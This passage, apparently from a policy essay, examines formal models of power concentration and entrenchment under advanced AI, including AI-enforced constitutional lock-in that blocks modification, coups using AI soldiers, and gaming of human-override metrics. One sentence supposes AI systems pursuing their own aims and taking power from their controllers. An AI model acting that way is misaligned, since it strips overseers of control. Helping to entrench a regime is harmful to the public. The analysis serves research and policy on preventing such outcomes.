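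A more direct test would record which developer had the best model each quarter and how long the best open-weight model took to match it. If the leader changed in one quarter out of four, the average lead would last a year. A lead that short would still be dangerous if it gave the developer enough time to do something irreversible, such as taking over a government. The record would also come from a period when people did most AI research, so it might be of little use for predicting how long a developer would lead if its AI systems improved themselves.

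### Papazyan's model of oligarchy

So far, the actors have had fixed rates of growth or fixed stakes. In Papazyan's model, which is not about AI, they choose how much power to build. The competitors may be families or organised groups. Power wears away without upkeep, and building it fast is disproportionately expensive. In each generation the competitors fight over a prize worth 1, and their chances depend on the differences in their power. If a competitor has a chance *p* of winning, one more unit of power is worth

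*λp*(1 − *p*)

Another unit of power is worth most when *p* is 1/2 and close to nothing when a competitor is almost sure to win or lose. Suppose *λ* = 4, maintaining the last unit of power costs 0.3, and three competitors have chances of 50%, 45% and 5%. Another unit is worth 1.00 to the first, 0.99 to the second and 0.19 to the third. The third lets its power decay while the other two race, leaving an oligarchy of two. If all three start close together, the race keeps them equal, but if one starts far ahead, the others give up and the leader becomes a dictator.

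Equality breaks down in large groups. When *N* competitors are equally powerful, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and another unit of power is worth *λ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². With the same values, which match one of Papazyan's simulations, this is 1.00 for two competitors, 0.31 for 12 and 0.28 for 13. With 13 equals, another unit of power is worth less than it takes to maintain. By contrast, a dictatorship can survive in a group of any size, because the many powerless people each have a tiny chance of winning, and together they give the dictator a reason to stay strong. Papazyan presents this as an explanation of the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that a few people come to control any large organisation.

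The paper concludes that only dictatorships and small oligarchies remain stable in large societies. This seems slightly too strong, because the paper's own conditions also allow a stable outcome in which nobody has any power. As the group grows, the first unit of power becomes worth less to each person, so eventually nobody acquires it unless it is free.

If the competitors are patient enough, equality at the highest level of power becomes the only stable outcome. Papazyan treats this result as uninformative because patient competitors will accept almost any one-off loss for a benefit that lasts for ever. But firms, states and perhaps AI systems may plan much further ahead than one generation, so modellers can't ignore this case. Equality can also survive if the prize grows fast enough with the size of the group. The model leaves out coalitions, which Papazyan plans to study next. If a million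 workers form one union, they may count as a single competitor, and a society of millions could behave like a group of five.

AI might change the costs in this model. If it cut the cost of upkeep from 0.3 to 0.1, equality could survive among up to 38 competitors instead of 12. The same change would make any dictator more powerful. A lower cost of upkeep would therefore help to preserve either equality or dictatorship, whichever a society already had.

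### Entrenchment as a low chance of exit

Papazyan points out that shocks can move a society from one kind of regime to another, but that the shock has to be larger the further the society has gone towards its present regime. A simpler way to model entrenchment is to give the regime a fixed probability *q* of ending in any year. Then

expected duration = 1/*q*

chance of lasting *T* years = (1 − *q*)^*T*

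| Chance of ending each year | Expected duration | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% |

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi use "lock-in" for a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in this century is reasonably likely, and at least as likely as human extinction. They describe two mechanisms. First, people could give advanced AI systems the task of enforcing a constitution. Such systems could copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and check that their goals had not changed. Forethought's summary of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, adds that the enforcer might prevent anyone from modifying the system. The second mechanism is the settlement of space. Enormous distances and the ability to destroy resources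 under attack could make a star system easy to defend, so whoever claimed it first might keep it indefinitely.

The two mechanisms prevent different ways for a regime to fall. Suppose a regime has a 4% chance each year of falling to an internal revolt and a 1% chance of falling to a foreign rival. If AI enforcement cuts the first to 0.05%, the total chance is still about 1.05%, and the expected duration is 95 years. A regime becomes entrenched for a millennium only if every such risk is close to zero, so a modeller should look first for the most likely remaining cause of collapse. This is why MacAskill and Assadi have a global hegemon in mind when they describe one actor locking in a system of government.

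The chance of exit can also fall over time. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses them to secure 20 more, and by then has AI that can entrench the regime for good. Suppose the regime has a 5% chance of ending in each of the first 30 years and a 0.1% chance in each year after that. It has only a 21% chance of surviving the first 30 years, but its expected duration is about 230 years, because the regimes that do survive that period would last so long that they account for almost all of the average.

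Uncertainty about *q* has a similar effect. If 5% and 0.1% seem equally likely, the expected duration is the average of 20 and 1,000 years, which is 510. Averaging the two probabilities first would give 2.55%, and an expected duration of 39 years.

Past data can do little to settle which is right. A regime with a 5% chance of ending each year has a 36% chance of surviving 20 years, so two decades of stability are weak evidence of entrenchment. Researchers could pool data from many regimes, but those regimes all relied on human supporters who could grow old or change sides. MacAskill and Assadi base their argument on what future technology would make possible, and they claim only that the mechanisms are plausible.

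Power can become entrenched without being concentrated. If star systems are easy to defend, the result might be many groups that can't conquer one another. Lock-in would then preserve whatever division of power existed when settlement began, so MacAskill and Assadi recommend distributing power before then. They also suggest that major treaties should lapse unless governments renew them. If an arrangement had a 0.1% chance of ending each year, adding a 10% chance of non-renewal every ten years would cut its expected duration from 1,000 years to about 91. This would work only if whoever enforced the arrangement respected a vote to end it.

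### Which conclusions survive other assumptions

Some of these results hold under a wide range of assumptions, but each depends on at least one condition that advanced AI or a government could change.

| Conclusion | What can change without affecting it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| A country that grows faster than the rest comes to dominate world output | Its starting share and the size of the growth gap | Copying that is fast enough to stop the gap from widening |
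| Repeated contests leave one side with everything | The value of *m* | Losers who can rebuild |
| High training costs leave room for only a few developers | Which developers survive | A market that grows as fast as the costs |
| Equality breaks down in large groups | Whether power makes it cheaper to gain more power | Patient competitors, a prize that grows fast enough, or possibly coalitions |
| An entrenched regime lasts for centuries | Which exits AI closes | One remaining exit with a substantial chance of success |

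The models' predictions about the direction of an effect are more robust than their predictions about final outcomes. Slower copying raises the leader's eventual share at every growth rate in the first table, and a higher *m* favours the stronger side in both single and repeated contests. Whether the leader reaches 90% of world output, or wins a contest with near certainty, depends on values of *φ* and *m* that nobody has measured for AI. Even without these values, a government can see that permanent domination would be less likely if rivals could still copy, losers could rebuild and at least one exit stayed open.

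## Choosing between rigour and generality, and testing the model

The models of growth, contests and entrenchment each leave out something that another includes, so a single large model that combines supporters, coups, chips and votes is appealing. Population biologists argued in the 1960s about whether to build similarly comprehensive models, and their argument still shapes how people think about what a model can achieve.

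### Levins's three strategies

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, imagined a complete model of a changing community of species. It might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. Good computers could not solve the equations, and even if they could, the solution would mean nothing to the people reading it. Biologists therefore have to simplify. Levins claimed that no manageable model can maximise generality, realism and precision together, and he described three strategies that each give up one of them:

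- Fishery biologists give up generality. They measure one population closely and make exact short-term predictions about it.
- Physicists who move into biology often give up realism. They write simple equations for predators and prey in general, and hope that the errors cancel out.
- Levins himself preferred to give up precision. He assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so his conclusions were about more and less.

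Research on power uses all three strategies. A detailed study of one ministry's dependence on one supplier gives up generality. The Shapley–Shubik index gives an exact figure for any committee but does not account for who is allied with whom. The finding that slower copying raises a leader's eventual share of world output gives up precision.

According to Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober complained in 1993 that Levins had not defined his three terms or shown why they conflict. They also compared two equations for the growth of a population of size *N*:

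d*N*/d*t* = *rN*

d*N*/d*t* = *rN* + *αN*²

Here *r* is the growth rate and *α* is the effect of crowding. The longer equation is more general, because it includes the shorter one as the case where *α* = 0, and it also takes more into account. If adding a term can improve a model in several ways at once, the trade-off does not look necessary.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had never denied this. He accepted that a poor model can improve in every respect, but held that a model near the limit can gain in one only by losing in another. He also thought the example confused mathematics with biology. To a mathematician, zero is a number like any other, but a species without predators does not suffer a special kind of predation. Selectorate theory has a similar problem. If a modeller sets the number of essential supporters to zero, a challenger has nobody to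 win over, and the theory no longer describes how the ruler could fall.

Later writers have mostly treated the limit as practical. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* defends Levins, arguing that he was writing about the practice of building models and not just their formal properties. Hasnes-Beninson reads him as saying that a model that maximised all three would be unmanageable. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, complains that the debate still focuses too much on what models represent and too little on practical constraints.

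The practical reading seems right, and it means the limit can change. Better records of how governments use AI would allow more precise models without making them less general. Faster computers would help less, because people would still have to understand the results.

### Rigour, precision and realism

A model is rigorous if its conclusions follow from its stated assumptions. It is precise if it gives exact numbers, and realistic if its assumptions match the processes that matter for the question. People often confuse rigour with precision because both look mathematical. The 23% estimate of the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future is fairly precise, but it is no more reliable than the gut estimates behind it. Oberman's ranking of positions by the futures they leave open is rigorous but gives no numbers.

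Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report on when a lead in AI becomes permanent, shows how the three can come apart. In this model, a leading bloc and a follower differ in the quality of their AI and in how widely they deploy it. Better AI leads to wider deployment, with strength *ρ*, and wider deployment produces data that improve the AI, with strength *β*. Copying closes the gap in quality at a rate *c*, and market saturation closes the gap in deployment at a rate *s*. If hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the lead feeds on itself when

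*βρ* > *cs*

At the fastest rates that Sytsma considers, *c* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.36, so *cs* = 0.108. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, *βρ* is 0.09 and the lead fades. If both are 0.4, *βρ* is 0.16 and the lead grows.

The condition is rigorous because it follows from the equations. But it can't give a precise forecast, since nobody has measured *β* or *ρ*. Its realism depends on assumptions such as AI being a perfect substitute for human labour.

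Generality and precision conflict in models of power, because the numbers differ from one country or developer to another. Realism and precision often conflict too, because many important factors are hard to measure. Levins's example is an epidemic model that has to include how medical bureaucracies react. Officers' fears are similarly hard to measure in a model of coups.

A more general model can be just as rigorous, but its conclusions are usually weaker. For example, a rule that ranks one actor above another only if it leads in every domain is valid however the domains are weighted, but it can't rank a rich developer against a well-armed state because each leads in a different domain. Choosing between rigour and generality therefore mostly means choosing between strong conclusions about a few cases and weak ones about many. To reach strong conclusions about many cases, modellers have to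 rely on assumptions they can't check.

Extra detail doesn't always make a model more realistic. Levins points out that a model can reasonably say that plants need nutrients, but if it lists only zinc and magnesium, it implies that nitrogen doesn't matter. Similarly, a model in which rulers need "supporters" is vague but reasonable. If it lists only soldiers and tax officials, it implies that a ruler can ignore engineers and judges.

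### What each model assumes and covers

| Model | What it proves or computes | What it must assume | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting power indices | How often a member's vote decides the result | Members obey the rule and vote in a given random pattern | Committees and shareholder meetings |
| Moon and Boudreaux | How far decisive coalitions still consist of people | The analyst knows who really decides | Collective decisions involving AI |
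| Basteck and Lojkine's menus | Which outcomes a participant can bring about | Nobody gains by misstating preferences | Some votes and allocation procedures |
| Empowerment | How much information actions can carry into later states | A model of the environment | Mostly single agents in small worlds |
| POWER | Average reward from the best possible play | A distribution of goals | Agents in small worlds and games |
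| Heitzig and Potham | How reliably people can attain many goals | A list of goals and a model of behaviour | People living with AI systems |
| Oberman | What a person can guarantee as reliance on advice grows | A simple formula for reliance, and fixed goals | AI advisers |
| CINC and Beckley's measure | A single score for each state | Resources indicate power, combined by a chosen formula | Relations between states |
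| Concentration indices | How unevenly actors share a total | Who counts as one actor | Anything with shares |
| Selectorate theory | How much a ruler must pay, and to whom | Supporters are interchangeable | Rulers facing challengers |
| Coup and revolt games | When people join, or what an elite concedes | Known costs, prizes and chances of success | Coups, strikes and uprisings |
| Growth and copying models | A leader's eventual share of output | Steady rates of growth and copying | Countries and blocs |
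| Contest functions | Each side's chance of winning | How decisive resources are | Wars, lawsuits and commercial races |
| Papazyan | Which distributions of power can last | No coalitions | Competing families or groups |
| Sytsma | When a lead feeds on itself | Constant feedback strengths | Two rival blocs |

The most exact results in the table concern committees and small artificial worlds. Models that cover whole states rely on quantities that researchers have measured badly or not at all. No single model covers how somebody gains control of AI, how that person keeps it and what everyone else loses.

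### Joining small models together

Levins thought that a satisfactory theory is usually a cluster of models, and *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006) interprets his whole paper as a defence of using several idealised models. Some models in a cluster are nested, so that one explains a quantity which the next takes as given.

Three of the models above can be combined, as this example with invented numbers shows. In the selectorate model, the ruler kept 299 a year instead of nothing when AI cut the number of essential supporters from 1,000 to ten. Suppose the ruler spends all 299 on defence against a foreign rival who has resources of 200 and a 5% chance of attacking each year. A contest function gives the rival's chance of winning if it attacks. Multiplying this by 5% gives the chance that the regime ends in any year, which determines its expected duration.

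| How decisive resources are (*m*) | Expected duration with 1,000 supporters | Expected duration with ten supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 years | 40 years |
| 1 | 20 years | 50 years |
| 5 | 20 years | 169 years |

Automation makes the regime last longer whenever resources matter at all, but the size of the effect depends almost entirely on *m*. The modeller should therefore try to estimate *m* before refining anything else.

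The links between the models need as much scrutiny as the models themselves. This chain assumes that the ruler doesn't spend the money on luxuries and that the rival gains nothing from automation. It also leaves out the feedback by which a richer ruler could buy more AI and need even fewer supporters. If modellers don't state each link, readers may miss such gaps, and the combined model may contradict itself without anyone noticing.

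### One claim in several models

Levins also looked for robust theorems, his term for results that hold across models with different simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Suppose several models share a core assumption *C* but make different simplifications *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on. If *C* implies the same result *R* when combined with each simplification, *R* probably comes from *C* and not from a simplification. This inference is stronger when the simplifications vary more widely.

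Some appealing results fail this test. Two standard models imply that faster-growing populations are smaller on average, but Levins showed that adding deaths from outside predators to one of the models can reverse this.

Orzack and Sober objected that if every model is false, agreement among the models doesn't make the result true. Levins answered that the models are partly true, and that comparing them shows what the true part implies. Observation is still necessary to choose the models' shared core and to test what follows from it.

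The claim that replacing human cooperation raises the risk of concentration suits this test well, and the earlier models give mixed results. In selectorate theory, residents lose their public goods when the ruler needs ten supporters instead of 1,000, even if the ten can demand the whole budget. In the revolt game, automation shrinks the share of the prize that the elite concedes, though not always the amount. Replacing commanders matters only if they would not all have acted alike. AI units in the coordination game make a coup easier only if the plotters control them, and three AI seats on a committee become a dictator only if they vote together.

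In Sytsma's (2026) model in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, by contrast, an AI capability spreads as it becomes cheaper to reproduce, because more actors then have a reason to acquire it. If challengers can also replace people cheaply, the ruler's advantage may not last.

The claim that people lose leverage, or at least gain none, when AI replaces their cooperation is fairly robust. The claim that power becomes more concentrated is less robust, because it holds only when control of the replacements is limited to a few actors and nobody else can get equivalents. A government should therefore monitor who controls the replacements as well as how many people they replace.

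The agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. All of these models assume that human refusal was a check on power in the first place, and most assume that AI systems obey somebody. If AI systems pursued their own aims, their controllers might lose power too. Modellers also choose which models to compare, as *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* points out, and a modeller who looked only for agreement could have left out the coordination game.

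### Tests a model should pass

The first test is whether arbitrary choices change the conclusion. Sytsma dealt with uncertainty by running thousands of simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. Cutting capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changed the proportion of runs that ended in a decisive advantage by less than one percentage point. Widening the range for depreciation made no material difference either. These results are reassuring, but they concern quantities that economists already know fairly well.

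The ranges for *β* and *ρ* matter much more. Sytsma lets each vary from 0 to 1, because no evidence exists to narrow them. If every value in that range is equally likely and the two are independent, *βρ* is above 0.108 about 65% of the time. So when hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the lead reinforces itself in most cases, even with the fastest copying and saturation Sytsma considers. If both ranges stopped at 0.3, this would never happen at those rates. The share of simulations that end in dominance is therefore weak evidence of how likely dominance is.

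The choice of index can matter just as much. Levins measured the range of habitats a species uses with the same formula as the effective number of actors. He also used another measure, *B*, defined by

log *B* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is each share. Neither is the true measure, so he recommended reporting both. In his data on Puerto Rican fruit flies, *Drosophila melanogaster* ranked above one other species on one measure and below it on the other. For the 100 firms of which 60 run copies of one AI model, counting the copies as one actor gives 2.7 effective actors on the first measure and 8.6 on the other. Composite scores have the same weakness when a change of weights reverses a ranking.

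A model should also predict known historical cases better than a trivial rule does. In Baker and colleagues' data, a model that always predicted no coup would be right 92% of the time, although it would miss every attempt. Among the attempts, a model that always predicted failure would be right 55% of the time. The modeller must also test the model on cases that were not used to set its parameters, since a model with enough parameters can fit almost any record.

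A model is more impressive if it predicts something new. Levins judges a model by whether it generates "good testable hypotheses relevant to important problems", not by whether it is true. The licensing example implies that governments will enforce rules against their AI supplier more often if they have a ready substitute, even if the supplier's product is equally good. Researchers could test this now with ordinary disputes over software, long before any developer could threaten a state's survival.

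Finally, the modeller should name an observation that would count against the model. This is difficult with Sytsma's model, which allows leads either to fade or to grow, so neither outcome alone could refute it. But it would be a serious failure if researchers estimated that *βρ* was well above *cs* and the gap still closed over the next three years while hardware stayed plentiful. For this test to count, the modeller must have fixed the estimates and the deadline beforehand.

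### How far history can test a model of advanced AI

A model can pass all of these tests and still fail for AI more capable than any yet built. The coordination game shows why. No human unit joined a coup that needed 70% of the army unless the plotters could succeed with at most half of the human units. If they control AI units that make up a share *a* of the army, the share of human units they need is

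(0.7 − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

This falls to one half when *a* reaches 0.4. Nobody joins below that level, and everyone joins above it. If no army had ever been more than 10% automated, the historical record would look the same as if automation had no effect, so a century without such coups would not be evidence for or against the model.

Researchers can still test parts of a model against history. Records of past coups show whether officers follow one another, and oil states show how governments behave when they don't need their citizens' labour. Neither can show whether officers would behave the same way alongside machines that never refuse orders, or whether a ruler with AI soldiers would behave like the ruler of an oil state.

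Exercises can fill some of this gap. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people with the necessary skills. A tax office that ran without its AI systems for a week would give a modeller a figure that no historical source could supply. The exercise would need repeating as AI systems improved. If the results changed sharply from one generation of AI to the next, they would not be a sound basis for predicting the results for later generations.

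### When a measure becomes a target

Testing becomes harder once people have a reason to influence the measurements, a problem often called Goodhart's law. RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations. If a regulator then required officials to override 5% of them, officials could meet the target by rejecting trivial recommendations. Similarly, if every decisive coalition had to include a person, that person could approve everything.

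Firms could do the same with concentration indices. Suppose a company with 40% of the world's computing capacity splits it equally among four subsidiaries, and a regulator counts each as a separate actor. The company's contribution to the HHI falls from 0.4² = 0.16 to 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, although the same people still control all of the capacity.

Regulators can make this harder by using several measures that are difficult to manipulate together. They can also test power directly, for example with the training exercise in which similar committees get opposite recommendations. Keeping the details secret would prevent people from preparing for the test, but also prevent outsiders from checking it. As a reasonable compromise, regulators might publish the method and results but not the timing or cases.

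### The case against formal models, and a reply

One danger critics can point to in formal models is false precision. Sytsma sets an upper limit on how fast a lead in AI could widen by itself. The limit is the product of the share of a software speed-up that stays with the leader (0.25), the share of software progress that matters (0.5), the extra speed from automating research (3) and the recent rate of progress (1.4). This comes to about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds to 0.5. But the 0.25 is an assumption. A value of 0.1 would give a result of 0.21, and a value of 0.5 would give 1.05. Sytsma explains this, but a reader who saw only the final 0.5 in a table might take it for a measurement.

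Modellers also risk neglecting what they can't count. Levins observed that they usually begin with the variables they know best. For AI, those are chips, money and votes. Trust, fear and the power to shape what people want hardly appear in the table of models. A government that relied on these models might regulate data centres carefully but do nothing about persuasion.

The best reply is that informal arguments make the same assumptions without stating them. *Models of Diabrotica Populations*, a review of models of beetle populations, reports Onstad's observation that every model of a system has the same total number of assumptions, some explicit and others implicit. A model that doesn't distinguish males from females still assumes something about their numbers. Someone who argues that AI soldiers would let a dictator rule for longer is assuming that nobody else can redirect the soldiers,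 that rivals don't have equally good ones, and that the regime won't collapse for some other reason. Anyone who writes the argument as an equation has to take a position on each of these. Sytsma similarly complains that debates over leads in AI often rely on competing intuitions with no shared framework.

This reply is convincing about false precision, since an essayist who writes "very likely" is also making an estimate, and modellers can report ranges instead of single figures. It is less convincing about neglect, because writing down assumptions doesn't help if nobody thought of the missing factor. A historian who has read a regime's archives may be more likely to think of it than a modeller, so formal models and case studies are more useful together than alone. Levins's preferred strategy partly solves the problem of neglect, because a model can specify that trust falls when officials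 feel threatened, without putting a number on it.

### A checklist for judging a published model

- Who counts as an actor, what does "power" mean, and would another reasonable choice reverse the result?
- Which conclusions follow from the assumptions alone, and which depend on particular numbers?
- Did the modellers vary the quantities they know least about, or only the familiar ones?
- Do models with different simplifications reach the same conclusion?
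- Does the model beat a trivial rule on cases that the modellers did not use to build it?
- What observation, by what date, would count against it?
- Could an actor improve its score without giving up any power?
- What did the modellers leave out because they could not measure it?
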